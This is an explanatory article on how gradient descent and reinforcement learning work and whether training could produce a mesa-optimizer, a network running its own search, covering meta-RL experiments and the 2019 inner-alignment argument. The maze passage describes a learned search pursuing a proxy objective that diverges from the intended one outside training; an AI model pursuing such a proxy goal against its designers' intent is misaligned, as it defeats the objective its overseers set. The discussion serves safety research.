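# How gradient descent and reinforcement learning could produce a neural network that runs its own search

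## How gradient descent and reinforcement learning search for a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are numbers stored inside the network. A large language model has billions of them. People choose the network's layout and a measure of performance, and a training procedure then searches for parameter values that do well by that measure. AI safety researchers have asked whether this search could produce a network that runs its own search. Each time it ran, such a network would compare several actions or plans by scoring them, then output the one with the best score. A network that does this is called a mesa-optimizer. How likely training is to produce one, and what it would search for, depend largely on how the training search proceeds.

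### Following the slope

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses telling dogs from cats in photographs as a first example. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the network should map that list to 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. With arbitrary parameters, its output will be useless. To improve it, we need a single number that measures how wrong it is. This is the loss, L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. A simple choice of loss is the sum, over all the pictures, of the squared difference between the network's output and the correct label.

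The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales the step. Hanada compares the procedure to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness by putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, stopping it, and repeating. If η is small enough, each step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero, because one step changes the loss by approximately −η|∇L(θ)|². Suppose the network had one parameter and the loss were (θ − 3)². At θ = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With η = 0.1, one step moves θ to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. With η = 1, the step moves θ past the minimum at 3 to 6, where the loss is 9 again,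 and the next step moves it back to 0.

In a real network, the slopes come from backpropagation. A network is a long chain of simple operations, so the chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the loss with respect to any parameter. The computer runs the network forward on an example, then works backward from the loss through the layers, reusing at each layer what it has just computed for the layer after. One backward pass gives all the slopes. Using the entire dataset for every step would be slow, so each step uses a small random sample, called a minibatch, and the gradient varies from step to step. This noise can help the parameters move away from a bad solution. Hanada imagines a dataset in which several huskies stand in snow, so that the parameters can settle into the rule that snow means dog. On a minibatch without those pictures, that rule is no longer a stopping point, and the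 parameters can move away from it. Most language-model training uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by a running average of its past squared gradients, though *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes that some frontier training runs use a newer method, Muon.

Gradient descent is a search only in a limited sense, because it holds one network at a time. It never compares two finished networks and keeps the better one. It chooses each step using only the current parameters and the local slope, plus running averages in methods like Adam. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes each step equivalently as replacing the loss with a linear approximation around the current parameters and finding the best point on that approximation within a short distance. A much better network elsewhere in parameter space has no influence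 on the step unless the loss happens to slope down toward it from the current parameters. Gradient descent can find a local minimum, a point that no small move improves on, but this may or may not be the lowest point overall.

Unlike gradient descent, evolution strategies compare whole networks, although only near neighbours of the current one. These strategies add random noise to the parameters to make a population of altered networks, run each one, and shift the parameters toward the alterations that scored well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that evolution strategies need only forward passes, whereas backpropagation computes exact derivatives. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes recent work that used a population of 30, although researchers had long assumed that thousands were needed. It also finds evolution strategies competitive with reinforcement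 learning for fine-tuning language models. Networks are still usually trained with gradients, so whether training produces inner search is mostly a question about gradient descent.

### Where the signal comes from

The loss in the dog-and-cat example needs a correct label for every picture, but for many tasks nobody has the labels. Losing a game of Go, for example, tells a player the result but not which moves were bad. Reinforcement learning needs only a score. In the standard setup, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The network serves as the policy, π(a|s), which gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training aims to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually counting later rewards for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that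 arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

Gradient descent does not apply directly here, because the reward comes from a game, a simulator or a human judge, and none of these supplies a derivative. The policy gradient gets around the problem. Take a single decision, where action a earns reward R(a). The expected reward is the sum over actions of π(a|s)R(a), and its gradient is

∇ Σ π(a|s) R(a) = Σ R(a) ∇π(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) R(a) ∇log π(a|s) = E[R ∇log π(a|s)]

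The middle step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π. The final expression is an average over actions that the policy samples, so one can estimate it by running the policy and recording the rewards. The vector ∇log π(a|s) points in the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable, and the reward sets how far to go. The calculation does not require a derivative of the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not require a derivative of the environment either, because over a long episode the rules that carry one state into the next do not contain θ and so drop out of the gradient. The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) still starts from it for language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is an entire response.

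Gradient descent and reinforcement learning therefore work together. Reinforcement learning supplies the quantity to improve and the data for estimating its slope. Gradient descent (strictly ascent, since reward should go up) changes the parameters. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce given answers, is equivalent to the policy gradient when the actions come from a fixed dataset instead of the policy and every action gets a score of 1. Some other reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, don't use the policy gradient. Q-learning trains a predictor of the return that each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest prediction. When the predictor is a neural network, gradient descent trains it by reducing its prediction error.

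### A policy with one parameter

An example with two actions, A and B, shows the practical difference between a reward and a label. The policy picks A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases and equals one half at θ = 0. Action A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1.

The slope of log σ(θ) is 1 − σ(θ), which is 0.5 at the start. If the policy samples A, the update is the learning rate times the reward times that slope, or 1 × 1 × 0.5. So θ becomes 0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the policy samples B, the reward is 0, so θ doesn't change. If a teacher supplies the label "A" instead, the supervised loss is −log σ(θ) and its gradient is −0.5, so the step also takes θ to 0.5. The supervised update happens every time, while the reinforcement learning update happens only when the policy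 samples A.

Averaged over both outcomes, the reinforcement learner moves θ by 0.25 per trial, half the supervised step. This disadvantage is mild, but it becomes severe when the policy rarely samples the rewarded action. At θ = −5 the probability of A is 0.0067, so the policy samples A about once in 150 trials, and θ does not change in the others. The supervised label would move θ by 0.99 on the first trial. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only actions the policy samples, so the data contain no evidence that A is rewarded until A comes up by chance.

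Most practical versions, however, subtract a baseline from each reward, typically an estimate of the average return in that state. With a baseline of 0.5 in the example at θ = 0, sampling A counts as +0.5 and sampling B as −0.5. Sampling A then raises θ by 0.25, and sampling B lowers the probability of B, which also raises θ by 0.25. The average step is unchanged, but the step no longer depends on which action was sampled. An unrewarded sample can therefore be informative, but it shows only that the action did worse than average. With two actions, that identifies the other as better. A language model picks among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so learning that one did worse than average reveals very little about which others would do better.

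A policy can also stop taking a rewarded action that it used to take. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained a simulated bidder in repeated first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. A bid had to be above 5 to win, and losing bids earned nothing. The bids started around 10. At one of the learning rates tested, all three runs of plain REINFORCE improved briefly and then collapsed to near-zero reward. According to the paper, the bidder improved by lowering its bids toward 5, until an update pushed most of them below it. After that, almost every sample returned zero, and in plain REINFORCE a zero return contributes nothing to the update. Adding a baseline did not prevent the collapse at that learning rate, but capping the size of each step kept the reward high. This is a toy environment with three runs per setting, so the collapse rates are little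 guide to other settings. But the zero update follows from the same arithmetic as in the one-parameter policy, and it also applies to language models. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) derives it for a problem on which every sampled answer fails.

Engineers can widen the range of actions a policy tries by making it take a random action a fixed fraction of the time, or by adding a bonus for actions it has seldom taken. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning, which explores by varying actions, from evolution strategies, which explore by varying parameters. None of these methods specifies what the network should compute internally. If a policy trained by gradients comes to plan ahead, it must do so through small parameter changes, most of which improved the actions it was already producing.

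### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines terms for a search that produces another search. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A training process fits this definition because it searches through parameter settings. The paper calls this process the base optimizer, and the loss or expected reward it uses to judge parameters is the base objective. A trained network that also fits the definition is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to rank its own options is the mesa-objective.

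Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that falls outside the definition. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search through alternatives. A person did that earlier, looking through possible designs for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues put image classifiers in general in the same category, because they turn pixels into a label without searching, even though gradient descent has tuned them to make few errors. On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results can't establish that it is one. A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it has learned is a search, and not a second agent inside the network.

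Nobody writes down the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues express its relation to the base objective as one maximization inside another:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first part of the formula, training picks the parameters θ whose policy does best by the base objective. In the second, a network with parameters θ picks the policy that does best by its mesa-objective, O_mesa. Both parts are idealized, since gradient descent may not find the best parameters and a learned search would make mistakes. Even so, the formula shows that O_mesa affects the first part only through the behaviour it leads to. In the paper's example, a maze agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. An inner search that ranks routes by whether they reach a door could choose the same routes, and earn the same reward, as one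 that ranks them by whether they reach something red. The base objective would then give no reason to prefer either. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two searches would lead the agent to different places.

Gradient descent searches over parameters during training, and each step makes a lasting change that has to work in every situation the network will meet. An inner search looks for actions or plans while the parameters stay fixed. In a maze, it compares the left corridor with the right one, and its conclusion only has to suit that maze. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that some tasks favour shifting work from gradient descent to an inner search.

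### Search that programmers write and search that training finds

Many AI systems search when they run because someone programmed them to. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising lines of play several moves deep and keeps statistics on how they turn out. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and which positions are winning, but the loop that tries out the moves is ordinary code. In AlphaGo, an earlier program in the same family, the search also helps to train the network. In *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Dwarkesh Patel explains that the tree search gives the network a target at every move by suggesting a better action, whereas training a language model with a plain policy gradient requires working out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer.

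TreeQN moves the search inside the network. It is a Q-learning agent that estimates the value of each action by building a small tree of possible future states in its own internal representation. Gradient descent sets the parameters, but the designers specified the tree, so Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN as an optimizer by design. Neither system is evidence that training will produce a search that nobody designed, but both make the possibility concrete. A sufficiently expressive network with no built-in tree might learn a similar algorithm because that algorithm earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization. The search would then be in the learned weights, and the source code would contain no labelled search loop.

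Strong play would not show that a network runs its own search. Jang, who has been rebuilding AlphaGo, told Patel that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can stand in for a simulation that runs so deep into the game tree. A network may have absorbed the results of many searches without performing any itself, so researchers have to look at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one fact from those activations, such as which exit a maze agent will reach ten moves later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers overwrite the activations that encode one exit with those that encode another while the network runs, and check whether the agent changes course.

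## Recurrent networks that learn to learn (2016)

A network can also learn through its activations. A recurrent network passes some of its activations from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory called the hidden state. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of related problems, such as fitting curves. At each step, the network received a number x and the correct y for the previous step, and had to output the y that matched the new x. The function linking x to y changed between training episodes but always came from the same family. After enough training, the network could improve its predictions for a new function with its parameters frozen, so the improvement had to come from the hidden state.

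Hochreiter's networks learned from correct answers. In November 2016, two groups published papers that tried the same approach with rewards: *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind. Both groups reported that a slow reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusted the weights, had produced a network whose activations carried out a second, much faster one.

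### How RL² works

Training in RL² consists of many trials, each with a task sampled from a distribution, for example a maze with a new layout and a new target. The agent plays several episodes of that task. After every action, the network receives the new observation, the action it just took, the reward, and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to the start of the task but the hidden state carries over. The hidden state resets only at the end of the trial, before a new task begins. The base optimizer is a policy gradient method called TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. It adjusts the weights to raise the total discounted reward over whole trials, and the weights do not change within a trial.

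A simple example is a bandit task, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. Here there are two arms, one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.1, and which arm is better changes from trial to trial. Ordinary training on a single bandit would store the better arm in the weights. When the better arm changes, a policy that always pulls the same arm averages 5 over ten pulls. A policy that tries one arm, then sticks with it if it paid and switches for good if it didn't, averages about 7.9. The second policy has to use the reward it received, so training to increase the total reward per trial favours weights that carry this information forward.

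The same objective can also reward exploration. A pull made to gain information may reduce the immediate reward, but any later reward it leads to in the trial counts toward the same total. If training scored each episode separately, exploring a maze in the first episode would get no credit for a shorter route in the second.

Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with algorithms people had designed for these problems. For bandits, these included the Gittins index, which scores each arm by its expected payout plus the value of learning more about it. The researchers also compared them on random tabular tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, where the agent has to learn which actions lead where. The table gives the average total reward per trial.

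| Task | Random play | Best designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Tabular task, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Tabular task, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² could do better on short trials partly because many of the designed algorithms aim for good long-run performance, whereas RL² was trained for the exact length of the trial. It fell behind on long trials. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins player's choices on the hardest bandit, and it matched the Gittins player. So the network was large enough to represent a better policy, and gradient descent could find one when given labels, but reinforcement learning had not found one.

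For the navigation test, the agent saw only images from inside a maze. It trained on 1,000 small mazes with two episodes in each. On new mazes of the same size, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The agent was evidently using what it had seen in the first episode, though not reliably, because it sometimes went back to exploring after it had already found the target. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

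### Bandits with structure

Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks that share some regularity. Their bandit networks had only 48 hidden units, and for testing they set the learning rate to zero. On two-armed bandits with unrelated payout rates, the network did better than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the last reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance.

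They then linked the arms, so that if one gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p. Pulling either arm now gave information about both. Networks trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index on such bandits. These networks did worse than the earlier ones on bandits with unrelated arms, so the procedure they had learned was fitted to the kind of bandit they were trained on.

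Another bandit task had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5. An arm picked at random from the first ten pays 1.4 on average and the eleventh pays 0.55, so a player maximizing only the next reward would never choose the eleventh. But pulling it once and then taking 5 four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one earns about 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then went straight to the arm that paid 5.

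In a further experiment, the payout rates changed quickly during some episodes and slowly during others. Wang and colleagues fitted the network's choices with a simple learning rule that moves an estimate some fraction of the way toward each new reward. The best-fitting fraction was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The base optimizer's learning rate was zero throughout, so the network's own rate of adaptation was separate from it. The rule fitted better with an extra term for unexplained choices, which suggests that the network was not running exactly that rule.

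### The two-step task

All of these results concern the network's behavior. Neuroscientists use the two-step task to infer from choices how a decision was made. A model-free learner keeps a value for each action and raises it when reward follows. A model-based learner represents where each action tends to lead and uses this to choose an action, which is much closer to an inner search.

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the first choice is between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X three times in four and to state Y otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. In each episode, one state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A reward after a rare transition distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands in X, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 2, because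 reward followed it. A model-based learner switches to action 1, which is more likely to lead back to X.

The network switched, and its choices had the full model-based pattern, although the algorithm that trained its weights was model-free. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network worked like this rather than by planning. The odds of reaching X and Y never changed between episodes, so a table with four entries is enough: after a reward in X or no reward in Y, take action 1, and otherwise take action 2. Training could have stored that table in the weights, and using it involves no look-ahead. Wang and colleagues thought more varied tasks might produce something more explicitly model-based, and cited a 2007 experiment in which recurrent networks trained on random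 mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a standard method of computing the best route.

### Was this mesa-optimization?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the two 2016 papers as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. Whether the networks qualified became a matter of dispute in 2020. Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, said in an interview that a second learning algorithm had emerged in his group's networks without anyone designing it. A post on an AI safety forum described this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization. The post also presented it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce such systems, because the conditions seemed very general (a network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks).

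Critics had two replies. The first was that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts the result. An agent that cannot see which arm pays best is in a partially observable environment, where a good policy has to depend on what the agent has observed so far. An agent that looks down a corridor and then turns toward the door it saw there is also following a policy of this kind. Researchers happen to call such policies "learning algorithms" when the hidden fact is a payout rate. Critics objected to treating the result as new, not to the name. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) similarly concluded from bandit and gridworld experiments that meta-reinforcement learning agents learn to act well in partially observable environments made up of several related tasks.

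The second reply was that behaviour does not reveal internal structure. A network that picks whichever image paid off recently would pass many of these tests without weighing any options. Hubinger agreed that the results were not evidence about what went on inside the networks.

Defenders of the post answered that some of the behaviour, such as finding a way through a new maze quickly and reliably, was hard to explain without search. The navigation figures don't settle this, because an agent needs memory to head back to a place it has been, but it need not compare routes. Critics also warned against defining "search" too broadly. If every policy that adapts to its observations counts as a search, then any generally capable agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and finding one doesn't show how likely the more specific kind is.

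The critics seem right on both points, with one reservation. Theory describes the best policy for a distribution of tasks, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. The 2016 experiments provide mixed evidence on whether it does. RL² fell short on long bandit problems. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* included a visual task in which the agent had to work out from one trial which of two new images was rewarded. Even at the best settings, only 26% of runs with one recurrent layer and 43% with two reached top performance.

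### Looking at the hidden state

Some participants in the dispute thought the networks did more than follow a crude rule. They expected the hidden state to hold a running summary of the evidence, like the one a Bayes-optimal player would keep. A Bayes-optimal player starts from the true distribution of tasks, updates on each observation, and acts to get the highest expected return. For a simple bandit, it needs to remember only how many times each arm has and hasn't given a reward.

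Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four bandits. They trained a separate network to translate the states of one player into the states of the other, then checked whether the translated states led to the right outputs. Translating from the recurrent network to the Bayes-optimal player worked well, but the reverse worked less well, probably because the recurrent network keeps distinctions that don't matter. For example, the optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same, but the trained network may be in two different states. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) also found unnecessary distinctions in its recurrent layers, and got closer to the optimal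 states by adding modules for prediction.

On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had internal states that matched the optimal player's fairly closely. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random recurrent network gives almost every history its own state, so its states already encode the counts before any training. A perfect match would still not show that a network was searching. The network could use the counts to compute a score for each arm and pick the highest, which would be a very small search, or it could go directly from the counts to an arm. Its states and outputs would be the same either way.

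Training of this kind does not always produce a network that learns. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) used a bandit with a safe arm, which had a fixed payout, and an uncertain arm, and varied the uncertainty and the agent's lifetime. When testing the uncertain arm was worthwhile, the trained network explored and adapted. Otherwise, its dynamics encoded a fixed choice of the safe arm. Both behaviours were close to Bayes-optimal for their conditions.

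### What later theory has proved

Researchers now call this ability in-context reinforcement learning, by analogy with the in-context learning of transformers trained on prediction. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces a line of increasingly complex agents with memory from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system. Recent theory is mostly about transformers, which take in the whole history at once instead of compressing it into a hidden state.

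Some of these transformers learn by imitating records of an existing reinforcement learning algorithm at work, so it is no surprise that they behave like one. The 2016 networks had only reward to go on, and theory for that case is much thinner. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified transformer trained to predict values, meaning the expected return from each state under a fixed policy. A standard way to learn values is temporal difference (TD) learning, which repeatedly applies

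v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. The rule moves the value estimate for s toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′. With certain weights, each layer of the transformer performs one such update on the history in its input, so a deeper network gets closer to the true values.

The 2025 paper proves that, as the number of layers goes to infinity, these weights are a global minimum of a training loss, the size of the average training update. When that loss is zero, training on average leaves the weights unchanged, but the proof does not show that training reaches these weights. In the experiments, 30-layer networks did end up with very nearly the predicted weights. They did so even when a Monte Carlo method replaced TD learning as the base optimizer. That method trains on observed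 returns and never uses the estimate for the next state, so the inner algorithm was not a copy of the outer one.

This is perhaps the clearest case of training without a teacher producing a known iterative algorithm inside a network. The algorithm resembles gradient descent more than tree search, because it improves one set of estimates step by step and never compares actions. The proof depends on a simplified form of attention (the operation a transformer uses to combine parts of its input), weights restricted to a certain pattern, and an input that lists every state.

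Two papers from May 2026 relax some of these conditions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for the softmax attention that real transformers use. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer network writes out its intermediate estimates, and each written step is one round of TD learning. The error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on the amount of experience in the input. Both papers still deal with predicting values, not choosing actions.

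Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, do cover choosing actions. They give weights that let one layer carry out an update of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, or of an actor-critic method, which improves a policy and a value estimate together. They also prove that training converges to such weights if it starts close enough to them. But the training is supervised, because its loss measures the distance between the network's output and the update the known algorithm would have made. None of these proofs shows that training on reward alone, as in 2016, will produce a network that improves its own policy.

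## The argument that training favours a network that searches (2019)

The networks of 2016 adapted to new tasks, but nobody had shown that they compared options, and it was unclear why gradient descent would favour a network that did. Hubinger and colleagues argued from general principles that inner search becomes more useful as a network has to handle more varied situations, because training can then do less to tune the network for each one. They also argued that a search can be a very short description of complicated behaviour, which would favour search if training tends to produce simple networks.

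### Two places to do the work

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) provides the argument's measure of how selective a choice is. The measure is based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit of optimization, so reaching the top quarter takes 2 bits, and finding the single best of 1,024 routes takes 10.

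Most policies do badly at a hard task, so performing well means ruling most of them out. Hubinger and colleagues assume that any given level of performance requires some minimum amount of this selection, measured in bits. Training can supply the bits by adjusting the parameters until the network contains finely tuned heuristics, or the network can supply them by ruling out bad actions each time it runs. Yudkowsky described a similar division in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimized it once, and it then searched for moves in every game.

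Whether a network benefits from running its own search depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network would gain nothing by searching. Developers also tend to use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which Hubinger and colleagues thought generally favoured heuristics. As examples of tasks that favour search, they gave AlphaZero's games, Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs of the time searched during play. They suspected that a plain Q-learning network could become good at chess only by learning something like a tree search, though critics soon disputed this.

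They also posted this part of the paper on an AI safety forum, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and a reader there proposed a game in which heuristics seem useless. In the one-player version, the player adds "A" or "B" to a string ten times, and after each addition the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the string. The player wins if the final string starts with a 1 in binary. The scrambling leaves no pattern to learn, so a heuristic wins about half the time. A player who computes the results of both options before the last move wins about three times in four, and one who checks all 1,024 sequences at the start almost always wins. Most tasks have far more pattern than this game, so heuristics can solve at least part of them.

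A network that searches can also work out a response to an unfamiliar situation immediately, whereas gradient descent can improve a heuristic only after the heuristic has failed.

### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a small optimization problem. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The symbols are:

- P is the number of bits of optimization that training can supply, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
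- x is the number of bits that the network supplies by searching each time it runs.
- f(x) is the number of bits of training it takes to build a network that can search that well.

Whatever training does not spend on building the search, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics, and the N situations have to share it. They do not have to share x, because the network can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The model assumes that training finds the x that gives each situation the most optimization in total:

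x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

where f(x) cannot exceed P. The paper does not specify f. Purely for illustration, take f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 bits. One more bit of search then costs about 2x bits of training, which would otherwise have given each situation 2x/N bits of tuning. More search is worthwhile as long as 2x/N is below 1, so x* = N/2. The budget runs out at x = 100, because building that much search takes all 10,000 bits.

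| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search adds only 2.5 bits of optimization per situation to the 1,000 that heuristics alone provide. With 100, it raises the total by a quarter. With 200 or more, the best use of training is to build the search and tune no heuristics. At 1,000 situations, the searching network has ten times as much optimization per situation as one that relies on heuristics.

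The gradual rise comes from the choice of f. Suppose instead that every bit of search uses up 100 bits of training, so f(x) = 100x. The best x is then 0 below 100 situations and the maximum, again 100 bits, above 100. Between N = 99 and N = 101, the best network switches from no search to only search, yet the total falls only from 101 bits to 100. If f had this shape in real training, a slightly more varied training set could change which kind of network training favours with hardly any effect on performance. A fixed start-up requirement has a similar effect. If a search needs 2,000 bits of machinery before it can do anything, on top of the x² in the first example, the best x stays at 0 until there are about 90 situations.

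### What the result depends on

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If one policy worked in all of them, the tuning wouldn't have to be divided among them. The quantity to maximize would be P − f(x) + x, and with f(x) = x² the best amount of search would be half a bit. Another reader of the forum version gave the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, which did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. Two stages of a video game might differ in every detail and still reward the same strategy.

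The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a search does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justified this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. A critic on the forum replied that a practical search has to include knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never lead back to an earlier point, but hard in general. One of the paper's authors conceded that the effort would vary, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The critic had a strong intuition that the opposite was true.

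This disagreement affects the toy model's conclusion. If the training needed to produce a given amount of search grows in proportion to the number of situations, more variety gives no extra reason to search. Suppose, for example, that f(x) = Nx²/100. The N in f(x) then cancels the N in the denominator, so the best amount of search is 50 bits whether there are 10 situations or 400. Beyond 400, the training budget is too small to produce 50 bits of search, so the best amount falls.

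The paper also offers no way to measure P or f(x) in a real network. When one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space, a reply suggested calculating the share of all possible parameter settings that reach a loss at least as low as the trained network's. On this definition of P, training has supplied 100 bits if that share is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The model also counts all x bits of a search as useful, though a network that predicts the consequences of its actions badly will choose the wrong ones. It can suggest that more varied tasks favour search, but not how varied the tasks have to be.

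If broader tasks do favour networks that search, developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by keeping tasks narrow. Hubinger and colleagues mention building many separate AI services, each for a restricted job, instead of one general system.

### Search as a compressed policy

The compression argument starts from the assumption that training is biased toward simple networks. When a task needs complicated behaviour, this bias favours short descriptions of that behaviour. A search can be a short description because the network stores a procedure for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves.

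The paper's example is a network that has to output a path through one long maze. It could store the path turn by turn, which takes 100,000 bits if there are 100,000 forks along the way with two exits each. It could instead store a procedure such as depth-first search, which follows a path to a dead end, then goes back to the last fork with an untried exit and takes it. A programmer can write this in under 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. The program stays the same length however large the maze is, because the network receives the layout as input and does not have to store it. A strong enough bias toward short descriptions could therefore lead training to produce a network that solves any maze, even if training included only one.

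This goes further than the toy model, which gives almost no reason to search when N = 1. But the task must have structure that a short procedure can use. Positions in Go vary widely, yet a tree search guided by heuristics can deal with all of them. A classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from search, because noise has no structure to compress.

Search compresses behaviour into less space but takes longer to run, as Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A lookup table that behaved exactly like a given search would be enormous, because it would have to list an action for every case, but looking up an entry would be quick. The search has to generate options and compare them on every run. A preference for small networks therefore favours search, while a preference for fast ones favours stored answers.

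The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from short programs to simple networks. A loop that takes one line of code may be hard to express in a network's weights. The host, Daniel Filan, asked in which "language" optimizers are supposed to be simple. Hubinger did not know how hard it would be to write a search in weights, but guessed that it was not very hard. Hubinger cited theoretical results linking the functions that untrained networks tend to compute with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. But the biases of gradient descent itself are more complicated, and Hubinger said that researchers did not fully understand them. The 2019 paper also does not show that search is the shortest description of good behaviour on realistic tasks, since a compact set of heuristics might be shorter.

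### Whether small steps can reach it

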